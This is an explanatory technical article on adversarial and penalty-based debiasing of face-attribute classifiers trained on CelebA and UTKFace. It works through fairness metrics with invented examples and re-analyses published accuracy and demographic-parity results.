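# Accuracy and fairness trade-offs of adversarial and penalty-based debiasing in face-image classifiers

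## The task, the face data and the measures

A face-attribute classifier predicts whether a photographed face has a given attribute, such as a smile, wavy hair or an attractive appearance. Developers train it on photographs that people have already labelled, and it learns the pixel patterns that go with each label. Some of those patterns correlate with gender and age, so a classifier trained on the label "Attractive" gives it to far more women than men and to far more young faces than old ones. In research on algorithmic fairness, a sensitive attribute is a group membership, here gender or age group, on which the output should not depend. Debiasing means weakening that dependence.

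Two of these methods act during training. Adversarial debiasing (ADV) trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output or internal features, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. A fairness penalty (REG, short for regularisation) adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, and that term grows as the output becomes more dependent on the sensitive attribute. In both methods, the debiasing weight, λ, sets how much fairness counts relative to correct prediction. A larger λ usually narrows the gap between groups and lowers accuracy. The size of this trade-off depends on the method and on how one measures accuracy and fairness.

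### From photograph to decision

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, compared both methods with a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) trained for accuracy alone. An MLP is a stack of fully connected layers, and it works on a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 48 by 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives a list of 6,912. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number in the list by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. Engineers call this rule ReLU, and in symbols a whole layer computes

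h = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the constants. The outputs h become the input of the next layer. Han and colleagues' plain network has four layers. The last one produces a single number z, and a sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score is the network's estimate of the probability that the face carries the label. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12.

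The weights start out random. For each training photograph with label y (1 for yes, 0 for no) and score p, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A face labelled 1 adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. Training adjusts all the weights many thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss. This formula does not include gender or age, so the plain network serves as the baseline. Most other studies of face images use convolutional networks, which scan the picture for local patterns, but those networks also output a score.

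The decision is yes if the score is at least a threshold t, usually 0.5, and no if it is below. Some of the measures below use only the decisions and others use the scores themselves, and a method can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### What the network predicts, and for whom

In the central studies, the network predicts "Attractive". Age or gender is the sensitive attribute, which researchers use to compare predictions between groups. The plain network never receives the sensitive attribute as an input.

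Withholding gender from a classifier does little good, because the classifier can infer it from the pixels. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, the paper that introduced the CelebA face dataset, trained a network to predict forty facial attributes. It reached 98% accuracy on "Male" and 87% on "Young", but 81% on "Attractive", so gender is easier to predict from these photographs than the target label, attractiveness. Gender is also correlated with other visible traits. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found correlations of −0.79 between "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" and −0.67 between "Male" and "Heavy Makeup". A network that learns to associate lipstick with attractiveness therefore learns to treat men and women differently, even if it is never given their gender.

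CelebA is the main dataset used to test these methods. According to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the official page of the Hong Kong laboratory that built it, it contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, all from the internet, each with 40 binary labels. The laboratory releases it for non-commercial research only. A professional labelling company supplied the labels, and *Fairness GAN (2018)* quotes a description of its workforce as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on about 160,000 images of 8,000 people and ran the final test on images of another 1,000 people, so no celebrity appeared in both sets.

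Park and He treat CelebA's "Attractive" label as a record of the annotators' subjective judgement. The label is useful for fairness research partly because it has almost equal numbers of positive and negative examples and is strongly correlated with gender. It also resembles a verdict on a person, and *Fairness GAN* treats it as an allocative decision, comparable to hiring or admission to a programme. "Male" and "Young" are also annotators' judgements, with two values each. In studies of CelebA, "women" therefore means faces that an annotator did not mark as male, and the "older" group means faces that an annotator did not mark as young.

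*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of debiasing methods based on 45,079 training runs, gives CelebA's ratio of men to women as 1 to 1.40 and its ratio of young to older people as 1 to 0.29. It uses the CelebA labels "Wavy Hair" and "Smiling" as well as "Attractive", with gender and age as the sensitive attributes for all three.

The second dataset, UTKFace, has 23,705 images, about a ninth as many as the first. AICIP, the University of Tennessee group that distributes it, labels each face with an age from 0 to 116, one of two genders and one of five racial categories. DEX, an algorithm that estimates age from a face, produced the initial labels, and one human annotator then checked them. UTKFace has no counterpart to "Attractive", so classifiers have to predict one of the demographic labels instead. In *FFB*, Han and colleagues predict a two-way age label and take gender and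 race as sensitive attributes. In *SHaSaM (2026)*, a method for fair attribute recognition, the network predicts gender, and age and ethnicity are the sensitive attributes. Papers also divide young from old at different ages. The two age classes in *FFB* have a ratio of 1 to 1.15, whereas the larger class in *FairNVT (2026)* contains 64% of the images. UTKFace results from different papers may therefore be for quite different tasks.

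Both datasets are still standard. *FairNVT* tests on both, as does *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs (2026)*, which compares methods including gap penalties and adversarial training.

### Where debiasing enters

*Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) sorts debiasing methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving some examples more weight, relabelling some of them, or adding synthetic faces to balance the groups. Post-processing changes the trained classifier's decisions but not the classifier itself, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. In-processing, which includes both adversarial debiasing and fairness penalties, changes the training itself. It keeps the photographs and labels the same but alters the quantity that training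 minimizes, and therefore the weights the classifier learns.

Some methods fit the scheme only loosely. For example, Rajabi and colleagues' system alters each photograph so that an existing classifier's scores depend less on gender, without changing the classifier's weights.

In-processing uses the sensitive attribute of every face during training, but the finished classifier, like the plain network, needs only a photograph to produce a score. *FFB* gives this practical advantage as one reason for concentrating on in-processing. Separate thresholds, by contrast, require somebody to establish each new person's gender or age group before the system can classify them.

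### Measuring correct prediction

Eight invented faces illustrate most of the measures. Group A has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. Group B has scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with labels 1, 0, 1 and 0. The table ranks all eight by score and applies a threshold of 0.5. At each rank, precision is the share of faces down to that rank with label 1, and recall is the share of the four faces with label 1 that appear by that rank.

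| Rank | Group | Score | Label | Decision | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 1 | yes | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 1 | yes | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 | 1 | yes | yes | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | A | 0.6 | 0 | yes | no | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | B | 0.4 | 0 | no | yes | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 6 | A | 0.3 | 0 | no | yes | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| 7 | B | 0.2 | 1 | no | no | 4/7 | 4/4 |
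| 8 | B | 0.1 | 0 | no | yes | 4/8 | 4/4 |

Accuracy is the fraction of decisions that match the label:

accuracy = correct decisions / all decisions = 6/8 = 0.75

Average precision (AP) ignores the threshold and asks how well the scores rank positive faces above the rest. It goes down the list and adds up the precision at each rank, multiplied by the rise in recall at that rank:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

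where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at rank n. Recall rises only where a positive face appears, at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 7, and each time by a quarter. So AP = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 4/7 ≈ 0.89. The one badly placed face, a positive in group B with a score of 0.2, accounts for the whole shortfall from 1.

The same network can have high accuracy and low AP. Park and He trained a network to predict the label "Attractive" and evaluated it separately on four groups. Its accuracy was highest for older men, at 0.92, but its AP was also lowest for them, at 0.40. Few older men carry the label, so a network can be highly accurate by predicting that nearly all of them lack it. That scarcity also lowers AP, since random scores would give an AP close to the share of positives. Park and He therefore warn against reading the 0.40 as proof of poor ranking.

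### Measuring the gap between groups

The share of positives within a group is its base rate:

base rate of A = P(Y = 1 | A)

where Y is the recorded label. In the example both groups have a base rate of 2/4, or 0.50. CelebA is nothing like that. In Rajabi and colleagues' training set, 67.91% of the faces not marked male carry the label "Attractive", against 27.93% of those marked male. A classifier that reproduced every one of those labels would still give positive decisions to the two groups at rates 40 percentage points apart.

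Demographic parity counts such a difference as a violation, whatever the labels may be. It is the condition that the classifier's output is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For decisions Ŷ this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Demographic parity is stricter when applied to scores, because the whole distribution of scores must be the same in both groups, so that the shares of positive decisions are equal at every threshold. Real classifiers almost never meet either version exactly, so researchers measure how far a classifier falls short. They commonly use four measures, which Han and colleagues set out in *Retiring ΔDP*.

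ΔDP_b, where b stands for binary, is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive decisions at one fixed threshold:

ΔDP_b = | share of A with score ≥ t − share of B with score ≥ t |

At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four faces in group A and one of the four in group B receive a positive decision, so ΔDP_b = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The gap depends on the threshold. At 0.65, the shares are 2/4 and 1/4, and the gap is 0.25. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, computes a "demographic parity difference", which is the highest group rate of positive decisions minus the lowest. With two groups, this equals ΔDP_b.

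ΔDP_c, where c stands for continuous, compares the mean scores and needs no threshold:

ΔDP_c = | mean score of A − mean score of B |

Group A's scores average 0.65 and Group B's average 0.35, a difference of 0.30. Han and colleagues also use this difference as their fairness penalty, so in their experiments REG trains directly on one of the measures by which they later judge it.

ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves, takes in the whole distribution. A group's cumulative curve F(x) gives the share of its faces with a score of x or less; it climbs from 0 to 1 as x does. ABCC is the area between the two groups' curves:

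ABCC = ∫₀¹ | F_A(x) − F_B(x) | dx

With eight faces, the curves are step functions, so the area between them is a sum of rectangles. The curves coincide below 0.1 and above 0.9, so those ranges add nothing to the area.

| Scores from | to | F_A | F_B | Gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
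| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to 0.30. ABCC equals ΔDP_c here because group B's curve never drops below group A's. When the curves cross, ABCC is larger than ΔDP_c.

ABPC, the area between the density curves, does the same with f(x), the curve that shows how thickly a group's scores cluster around each value:

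ABPC = ∫₀¹ | f_A(x) − f_B(x) | dx

Calculating ABPC requires estimating smooth density curves from the scores, and four scores per group are far too few for that, so the example yields no sensible ABPC. ABPC ranges from 0 to 2, while the other three measures have a maximum of 1. Han and colleagues report all four as percentages, so the example's ΔDP_b would be 50 and its ABCC 30. ΔDP_b and ΔDP_c can be zero even when the two groups' score distributions differ, but ABCC and ABPC cannot.

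Another family of measures takes the labels into account. The equal-opportunity gap looks only at faces whose label is positive and compares the groups' true-positive rates, meaning the share of those faces that get a yes:

equal-opportunity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B) |

Suppose groups A and B each have two positive faces, and the threshold is 0.5. Group A's faces score 0.9 and 0.8, so both pass. Group B's score 0.7 and 0.2, so only the first passes. The shares of positive faces that pass are 1.00 and 0.50, which makes the gap 0.50. Unlike demographic parity, this measure would be zero for a classifier that reproduced every label in CelebA.

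Equalised odds asks for more. The groups must also agree in their false-positive rates, the share of negative faces that get a yes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1

*SHaSaM* reports equalised odds rather than the alternatives, on the grounds that deliberate misclassification can improve a demographic-parity figure and that equal opportunity overlooks unfair treatment of negative faces. In the example, one of group A's two negative faces, the one at 0.6, gets a yes and neither of group B's does, so the false-positive gap is 0.50, the same as the true-positive gap. Some researchers report the larger of the two gaps and some report the average, both of which are 0.50 for these eight faces. Others report the sum, which is 1.00.

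## What each method did to a plain network on CelebA

In an appendix to *Retiring ΔDP*, Han and colleagues ran both methods against the plain network on CelebA, with "Attractive" as the label to predict. The three versions differ in the loss they minimise. The plain network (MLP) minimises cross-entropy alone. REG adds the difference between the groups' mean scores:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × ΔDP_c

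In ADV, the adversary receives only the classifier's score. It has a loss of its own, which is high when it predicts the group badly, and the classifier trains to push that loss up:

loss = cross-entropy − λ × adversary's loss

The REG penalty is zero when the two groups' mean scores are equal, even if their score distributions differ in other ways. An adversary can use any difference between the distributions to predict group membership, so the classifier can reduce it to guessing only by making the distributions the same.

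The appendix text mentions only gender as the sensitive attribute, but its table also has a block of rows labeled for age. All figures are percentages.

| Sensitive attribute | Method | Accuracy | AP | ΔDP_b | ΔDP_c | ABPC | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | MLP | 79.12 | 88.06 | 44.17 | 44.11 | 46.70 | 44.11 |
| Age | REG | 66.28 | 86.08 | 2.10 | 14.02 | 65.69 | 17.21 |
| Age | ADV | 59.48 | 63.93 | 12.31 | 12.15 | 16.73 | 12.15 |
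| Gender | MLP | 79.12 | 88.06 | 42.21 | 41.87 | 43.61 | 41.87 |
| Gender | REG | 77.82 | 72.63 | 30.03 | 2.00 | 19.36 | 22.42 |
| Gender | ADV | 65.25 | 71.20 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 4.00 | 1.91 |

The plain network has the same accuracy and AP in both blocks because its training ignores the sensitive attribute, and only the grouping of the test faces changes. Its 42-point gender gap is close to the 40-point gap that Rajabi and colleagues found in the training labels, so most of the disparity was already in the labels. Its ABCC also equals its ΔDP_c, which means that the two groups' cumulative curves never cross, so no shared threshold can reverse the gap.

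### How much better than guessing

In the test set that Park and He used, 20,767 of 40,520 faces (51.3%) are labeled "Attractive". A classifier that gave every face that label would therefore have an accuracy of about 51% and a gap of zero on all four fairness measures. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that random scores give an AP of about the share of positives, so the baseline for AP is also about 51%.

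The plain network scores about 28 points above the 51.3% guessing baseline in accuracy and about 37 points above it in AP. The next table shows how much of each lead remained after debiasing and what share of the plain network's gap each method removed.

| Sensitive attribute | Method | Accuracy lead kept | AP lead kept | ΔDP_b removed | ABCC removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | REG | 54% | 95% | 95% | 61% |
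| Age | ADV | 30% | 34% | 72% | 72% |
| Gender | REG | 95% | 58% | 29% | 46% |
| Gender | ADV | 50% | 54% | 95% | 95% |

For each sensitive attribute, ADV lost similar shares of its lead in accuracy and its lead in AP. REG lost mostly accuracy when the attribute was age and mostly AP when it was gender.

### Age

With age as the sensitive attribute, REG lowered accuracy by 13 points but AP by only 2. AP does not depend on a threshold, so the network most likely still ranked the faces well but its scores had shifted relative to the 0.5 threshold.

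The eight invented faces from the previous section show how this can happen. Suppose training halves every score. The order of the faces stays the same, so AP is still 0.89. The highest score is now 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.5 no face gets a yes. Accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.50 and ΔDP_b drops from 0.50 to 0, while ABCC only halves, from 0.30 to 0.15. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores all the original decisions, so accuracy returns to 0.75 and ΔDP_b to 0.50.

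The REG row for age shows much the same pattern: a nearly intact AP, a large loss of accuracy, a tiny ΔDP_b and a much less impressive ABCC. Shrinking the scores can't fully explain this result, since halving them would leave the cumulative curves uncrossed, and REG's curves must cross because its ABCC of 17.21 is larger than its ΔDP_c of 14.02. Even so, the small ΔDP_b doesn't hold across thresholds. ABCC is the average of ΔDP_b over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so REG's gap between young and old averages 17 points, about eight times the 2.10 at the reported threshold. Moving the threshold to recover the lost accuracy would probably bring back part of the age gap, but the table reports decisions at only one threshold, so how much is unknown.

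ADV did worse. Its accuracy of 59.48% is 8 points above a constant yes, and its AP of 63.93 is less than 13 points above random ranking. A crude alternative makes a useful comparison. Take the plain network, use its answer for a random 28% of faces, and say yes to the other 72% without looking at them. The age gap shrinks in proportion, to about 12.3 points, and the accuracy is

0.28 × 79.1 + 0.72 × 51.3 ≈ 59.1

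ADV ended up almost exactly there on both accuracy and ΔDP_b, so on age, adversarial training did scarcely better than discarding most of the plain network's answers at random. The other three debiased networks did better in the same comparison. Mixing the plain network with a constant yes until the gap matched theirs would give an accuracy of about 53% on age, against REG's 66.28%. On gender, it would give about 71% against REG's 77.82%, and about 53% against ADV's 65.25%.

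On age, REG has better accuracy, AP and ΔDP_b than ADV, but worse ΔDP_c, ABPC and ABCC. REG's ABPC is even worse than the plain network's (65.69 against 46.70), though the ABPC figures may be unreliable because several do not fit the corresponding ABCC figures.

### Gender

With gender as the sensitive attribute, REG lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points but AP by more than 15. The network's decisions at the 0.5 threshold stayed about as good as before, but its ranking of images got worse.

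A penalty on mean scores can lower AP without changing any decision. Suppose the network lowers the scores of the women it accepts to just above 0.5 and leaves the men it accepts near 1. The women's mean score falls towards the men's, so the penalty shrinks. But men who are wrongly accepted now rank above many women who are rightly accepted, which lowers AP. Raising the scores of rejected men to just under 0.5 has a similar effect. The published figures cannot confirm that REG changed the scores in this way, but they are consistent with it, since the difference in mean scores fell to 2.00 while the difference in positive decisions stayed at 30.03.

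REG lost almost all ability to rank faces beyond sorting them into yes and no. Its AP was 72.63, while the plain network reached 88.06 with nearly the same accuracy. A classifier with REG's accuracy of 77.82% would have an AP of about 75 if it made errors at the same rate on positive and negative faces and ordered the faces at random within each predicted group.

ADV reduced all four gaps to 4 points or less, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, to 65.25%. Its AP of 71.20 is nearly the same as REG's, so the choice between them depends on how someone uses the scores. For yes-or-no decisions at 0.5, REG kept almost all of the accuracy but left a gap of 30 points between women and men, while ADV nearly closed that gap but lost far more accuracy. For ranking faces or picking a top fraction of them, REG had almost no advantage over ADV, and its scores remained much further from demographic parity.

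ADV left a gap of 2 points on gender but 12 on age, and it still lost more accuracy on age. Nothing in the design explains this difference, and one unlucky training run could have produced it.

### Single figures from single settings

The table has no standard deviations, but *FFB* gives some idea of the spread. Han and colleagues trained a plain network on the same label ten times, with different splits and random seeds.

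| Plain network, "Attractive" | *Retiring ΔDP* | *FFB*, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.12 | 78.19 ± 0.44 |
| AP | 88.06 | 86.66 ± 0.64 |
| ΔDP_b, gender | 42.21 | 52.39 ± 1.27 |
| ΔDP_b, age | 44.17 | 41.90 ± 1.03 |
| ABCC, gender | 41.87 | 37.67 ± 0.98 |
| ABCC, age | 44.11 | 31.15 ± 1.17 |

Accuracy and AP agree to within 1.5 points. The gender gap differs by 10 points, about eight standard deviations, so chance in the split or the seed can hardly explain it, and something in the set-up must differ. Two plain networks can evidently predict attractiveness equally well and still have very different gender gaps. The large effects in the debiasing table, such as ADV's loss of 14 points of accuracy on gender, are far outside the spread that *FFB* found for a plain network. The 1.4-point difference in AP between REG and ADV on gender is not far outside that spread,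 and it deserves extra caution because Han and colleagues found adversarial debiasing unstable from run to run.

The results also cover only one setting of λ per method and attribute. A larger λ might have narrowed REG's gender gap while lowering its accuracy, and ADV might have lost less with a smaller one. On gender, REG has 77.82% accuracy and a ΔDP_b of 30.03, while ADV has 65.25% and 1.91. With one point per method, we can't tell which has the better trade-off between those two points. The run commands that Han and colleagues published with their code cover only tabular data, so we can't use them to determine which λ produced the CelebA rows or whether both methods were tuned equally.

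The table, which also gives each figure's percentage change from the plain network, contains misprints. It lists a 99.95% improvement for REG's ΔDP_b on age, but a fall from 44.17 to 2.10 is a 95.2% improvement. The error could be in either the percentage or the 2.10, since a gap of 0.02 would give 99.95%. REG's gap at that threshold is small either way. ADV's losses of accuracy and AP on age, 24.82% and 27.40%, lack minus signs and so look like gains.

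### Three conclusions, two blocks

Han and colleagues drew three conclusions from the table, and considered them similar to what they had found on tabular data.

They concluded that REG always achieves a lower ΔDP_c but a relatively high ΔDP_b. The gender results fit this well. REG trains on ΔDP_c, which was 2.00, while ΔDP_b was 30.03. The age results show the opposite, with a ΔDP_c of 14.02 and a ΔDP_b of 2.10, so "always" is too strong for faces. REG's ΔDP_c is also lower only than the plain network's, since ADV's is slightly lower than REG's on both attributes. For both gender and age, REG had a small gap on one measure and a much larger gap on the other.

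They also judged ADV the more promising method for achieving demographic parity. The gender results clearly support this, since ADV has the smaller gap on all four measures and three of the four differences are large. On age, ADV has the smaller gap on three measures, but its 12-point gap is far from parity, and randomly mixing the plain network with a constant yes does about as well. A low gap is also weak evidence of a good method when accuracy is low, because a classifier that ignores the photograph has no gap. However, in the later *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), ADV had lower accuracy and a larger parity gap than a parity penalty on Adult, a tabular income dataset.

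Their remaining conclusion is that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy. Both blocks support this, though the age block does so less strongly because a better threshold might have recovered some of REG's lost accuracy. Judged by ΔDP_c alone, REG did well on gender, removing 95% of the gap for a loss of 1.3 points of accuracy, but more than half of the difference between the score distributions remained, as measured by ABCC. Judged by ΔDP_b alone, REG nearly achieved parity on age, but ABCC was still 17 points after a loss of 13 points of accuracy. Only ADV on gender brought the two distributions close together, and it lost half of the plain network's accuracy lead over guessing.

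## The case for adversarial debiasing

REG's penalty compares only the two groups' mean scores, so it can miss a difference that an adversary would find. Suppose every face in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both means are 0.5, so ΔDP_c and the penalty are zero. An adversary could still identify every face's group from its score, since 0.5 means A and anything else means B.

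The case for adversarial debiasing is that developers do not have to say in advance which difference between the groups matters, because the adversary learns to exploit whatever difference remains. Edwards and Storkey (2015) called the adversary an "adaptive measure of dependence" in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*.

### From domain adaptation to faces

Edwards and Storkey borrowed the adversary from domain adaptation, the problem of making a network trained on one kind of data work on another. Researchers train the network's features until an adversary cannot tell which kind of data the features came from. Edwards and Storkey treated the two values of a sensitive attribute as two kinds of data. They compared their method with an earlier one that sorts people into clusters, using gender as the attribute in the Adult dataset and race in US hospital records. The adversary gave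 significantly better combinations of accuracy and demographic parity over most of the range they tried. They also trained a network to erase text printed over photographs of faces, and identified removing gender from a face as a harder problem for future work.

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer came to the method from particle physics in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016). They wanted a classifier whose scores would not shift with unknown measurement conditions, so they put the adversary on the score. Han and colleagues' ADV follows their design. Madras, Creager and colleagues returned to internal features in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) and proved what an adversary there can guarantee. Gong, Liu and Jain applied the idea to face recognition in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (2019). They split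 a face's features into parts for identity, gender, age and race, and trained the network so that the classifier for each attribute would fail on the other parts.

### The training loop

The classifier and the adversary train on the same expression in opposite directions:

min over classifier, max over adversary: task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary's loss is its cross-entropy in predicting the group, so better predictions of the group raise the whole expression. Louppe and colleagues alternate between training the adversary and training the classifier:

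1. Take a batch of training examples and compute their scores.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the adversary's weights so that it predicts the group better from the scores. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times, K.
3. Take a new batch, hold the adversary fixed, and adjust the classifier's weights to lower the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.
4. Return to step 1.

Edwards and Storkey use the simplest version, with one adversary step for each classifier step. When training ends, the developer discards the adversary.

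Many image systems use a gradient reversal layer instead of alternating between updates to the network and the adversary. The layer sits between the network's features and the adversary. It passes the features forward unchanged, but in the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient. A single pass can then train everything, because the adversary's weights move to lower its loss while the weights that produce the features move to raise it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses this design in a hiring model. The paper writes the loss as the task loss plus λ times the gender loss, and the reversal layer supplies the minus sign for the weights that produce the features.

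The adversary can be small. The one in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) has three layers and works on averaged image features. Its learning rate is five times that of the network it is trained against, which should help it keep up as the features change.

In another variant, Gong and colleagues train the features so that the adversary gives every group the same probability. Raising the adversary's loss without limit can instead make it confidently wrong, and wrong answers that follow a pattern still reveal the group.

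### What the best adversary's loss measures

Suppose the classifier stays fixed and the adversary trains until it cannot improve. For a face with a given score, its best prediction is the true share of each group among faces with that score. Its cross-entropy is then

lowest adversary loss = H(S | score) = H(S) − I(score; S)

where S is the sensitive attribute. H(S), the entropy, is the uncertainty about a face's group before anyone sees the score, and H(S | score) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reduction, I(score; S), is the mutual information between score and group. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, which is demographic parity in its strict form. Putting the lowest loss into the classifier's objective gives

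task loss − λ × [H(S) − I(score; S)] = task loss + λ × I(score; S) − λ × H(S)

The last term depends only on the mix of groups in the data, so the classifier cannot change it. Against a perfect adversary, the classifier therefore minimises its task loss plus λ times the mutual information. Adversarial training is in this sense also a penalty method, in which the adversary estimates the penalty.

In the example of eight invented faces, half belong to each group, so H(S) is ln 2, or 0.693. At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four faces classified yes are in group A, and three of the four classified no are in group B. An adversary given only these decisions can predict the group with 75% confidence, which lowers its cross-entropy to 0.562. The difference, 0.131, is the mutual information between decision and group.

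Mutual information does not change when a classifier rescales its scores. Halving all eight scores reduced ΔDP_b from 0.50 to 0, but an adversary can infer the protected attribute from a halved score of 0.45 as easily as from the original 0.9. Moving scores to one side of the threshold, as REG seems partly to have done on age, therefore would not stop a good adversary from predicting the attribute.

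Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, show that adversarial debiasing can learn a correction by itself. Their artificial data has two inputs: the group, r, and u, which equals r plus noise. An ordinary model gave both a weight of 0.7. Deleting r would not remove the group information, because u also contains it. The adversarially trained model used 0.6u − 0.6r, which cancels r and leaves only the noise.

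Louppe and colleagues prove that if some classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of the attribute, the solution of the game is such a classifier. If none exists, as in CelebA, where the labels themselves differ by 40 points between women and men, λ determines how much accuracy to give up. The proof also assumes that the adversary reaches its optimum after every change in the classifier. A weaker adversary has a loss higher than H(S | score), so training rewards the classifier as if it had removed information that is still there. Louppe and colleagues say that convergence with a limited number of adversary steps remains unproven. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof needs loss functions of a shape that, they acknowledge, neural networks seldom have.

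### The score or the internal features

An adversary on the score takes one number per face as input, which is all that Louppe and colleagues' proof requires. Madras and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee for an imagined organisation that sells features to customers who may not care about fairness or may even want to discriminate. If the features reveal nothing about a person's group, no classifier that a customer builds on them can treat the groups differently.

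To prove it, they score the adversary by

success = share of A recognised + share of B recognised − 1

An adversary can copy any yes-or-no classifier that uses the features by guessing A for each yes and B for each no. With the eight faces, the copy guesses correctly for three of the four in each group, so its success is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.50, which equals ΔDP_b. The best adversary does at least as well as the copy, so its success is an upper limit on the ΔDP_b of every classifier that uses those features.

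By the same reasoning, an adversary has no advantage if its only input is the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, because it can do no better than copy them. Madras and colleagues note that adversarial training then amounts to adding ΔDP_b to the loss. The case for ADV over a simple penalty therefore depends on giving the adversary the continuous score or the features behind it.

Madras and colleagues compared the methods on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. They trained features with each method, then trained ordinary classifiers on those features to predict ten medical conditions. Features trained against an adversary gave the smallest equalised-odds gap on seven of the ten conditions. When the adversary received only the network's output, the features did about as well as those from a penalty-trained network.

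A new network trained to predict the age group from each set of features was right 76.1% of the time on features trained against an adversary, and 78.7% on both the ordinary features and those from the output adversary. Always naming the larger group would give about 74%. The output adversary had therefore left the features as informative about age as before. This matters little if a face classifier has only one task, but a good deal if developers reuse the network's features for others.

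### The projection term and the true label

Zhang and colleagues changed the classifier's update. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the classifier's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. At each step, training subtracts a small multiple of

g − proj_h(g) − αh

where α does the work of λ and proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h.

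For a classifier with two weights, where g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 1, the update without the projection is (2, 4). Subtracting it lowers the adversary's loss by 2 for each unit of step size, so the group becomes easier to predict despite the −αh term. With the projection, the update is (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). Subtracting this raises the adversary's loss by 1 per unit of step size and lowers the task loss by 13, compared with 22 without the projection. The projection removes the part of the task gradient that would help the adversary. The −αh term is still necessary because the projection alone would never make the adversary worse, and the randomness of small batches would probably let the classifier drift into helping it.

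Zhang and colleagues can also aim the method at a different kind of fairness by giving the adversary the true label, Y, along with the score. The best adversary's loss becomes

H(S | Y) − I(score; S | Y)

The adversary can partly predict a face's group from the label alone. In CelebA, for example, a face labelled "Attractive" is more likely to be a woman's. The classifier cannot change that, so training penalises it only for the information its score adds about the group beyond the label. This added information is zero when score and group are independent among faces with the same label, which is equalised odds applied to scores. Training the adversary only on faces with positive labels targets equal opportunity.

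The choice of fairness criterion in training has large effects. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) compares versions of Madras and colleagues' method. The version trained for demographic parity had a parity gap of 0.029 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.244. The version trained for equalised odds had a parity gap of 0.125 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.074.

### Results on tabular data

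Zhang and colleagues tested the version that gives the adversary the true label on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a face network. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for women and men became nearly equal.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
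|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

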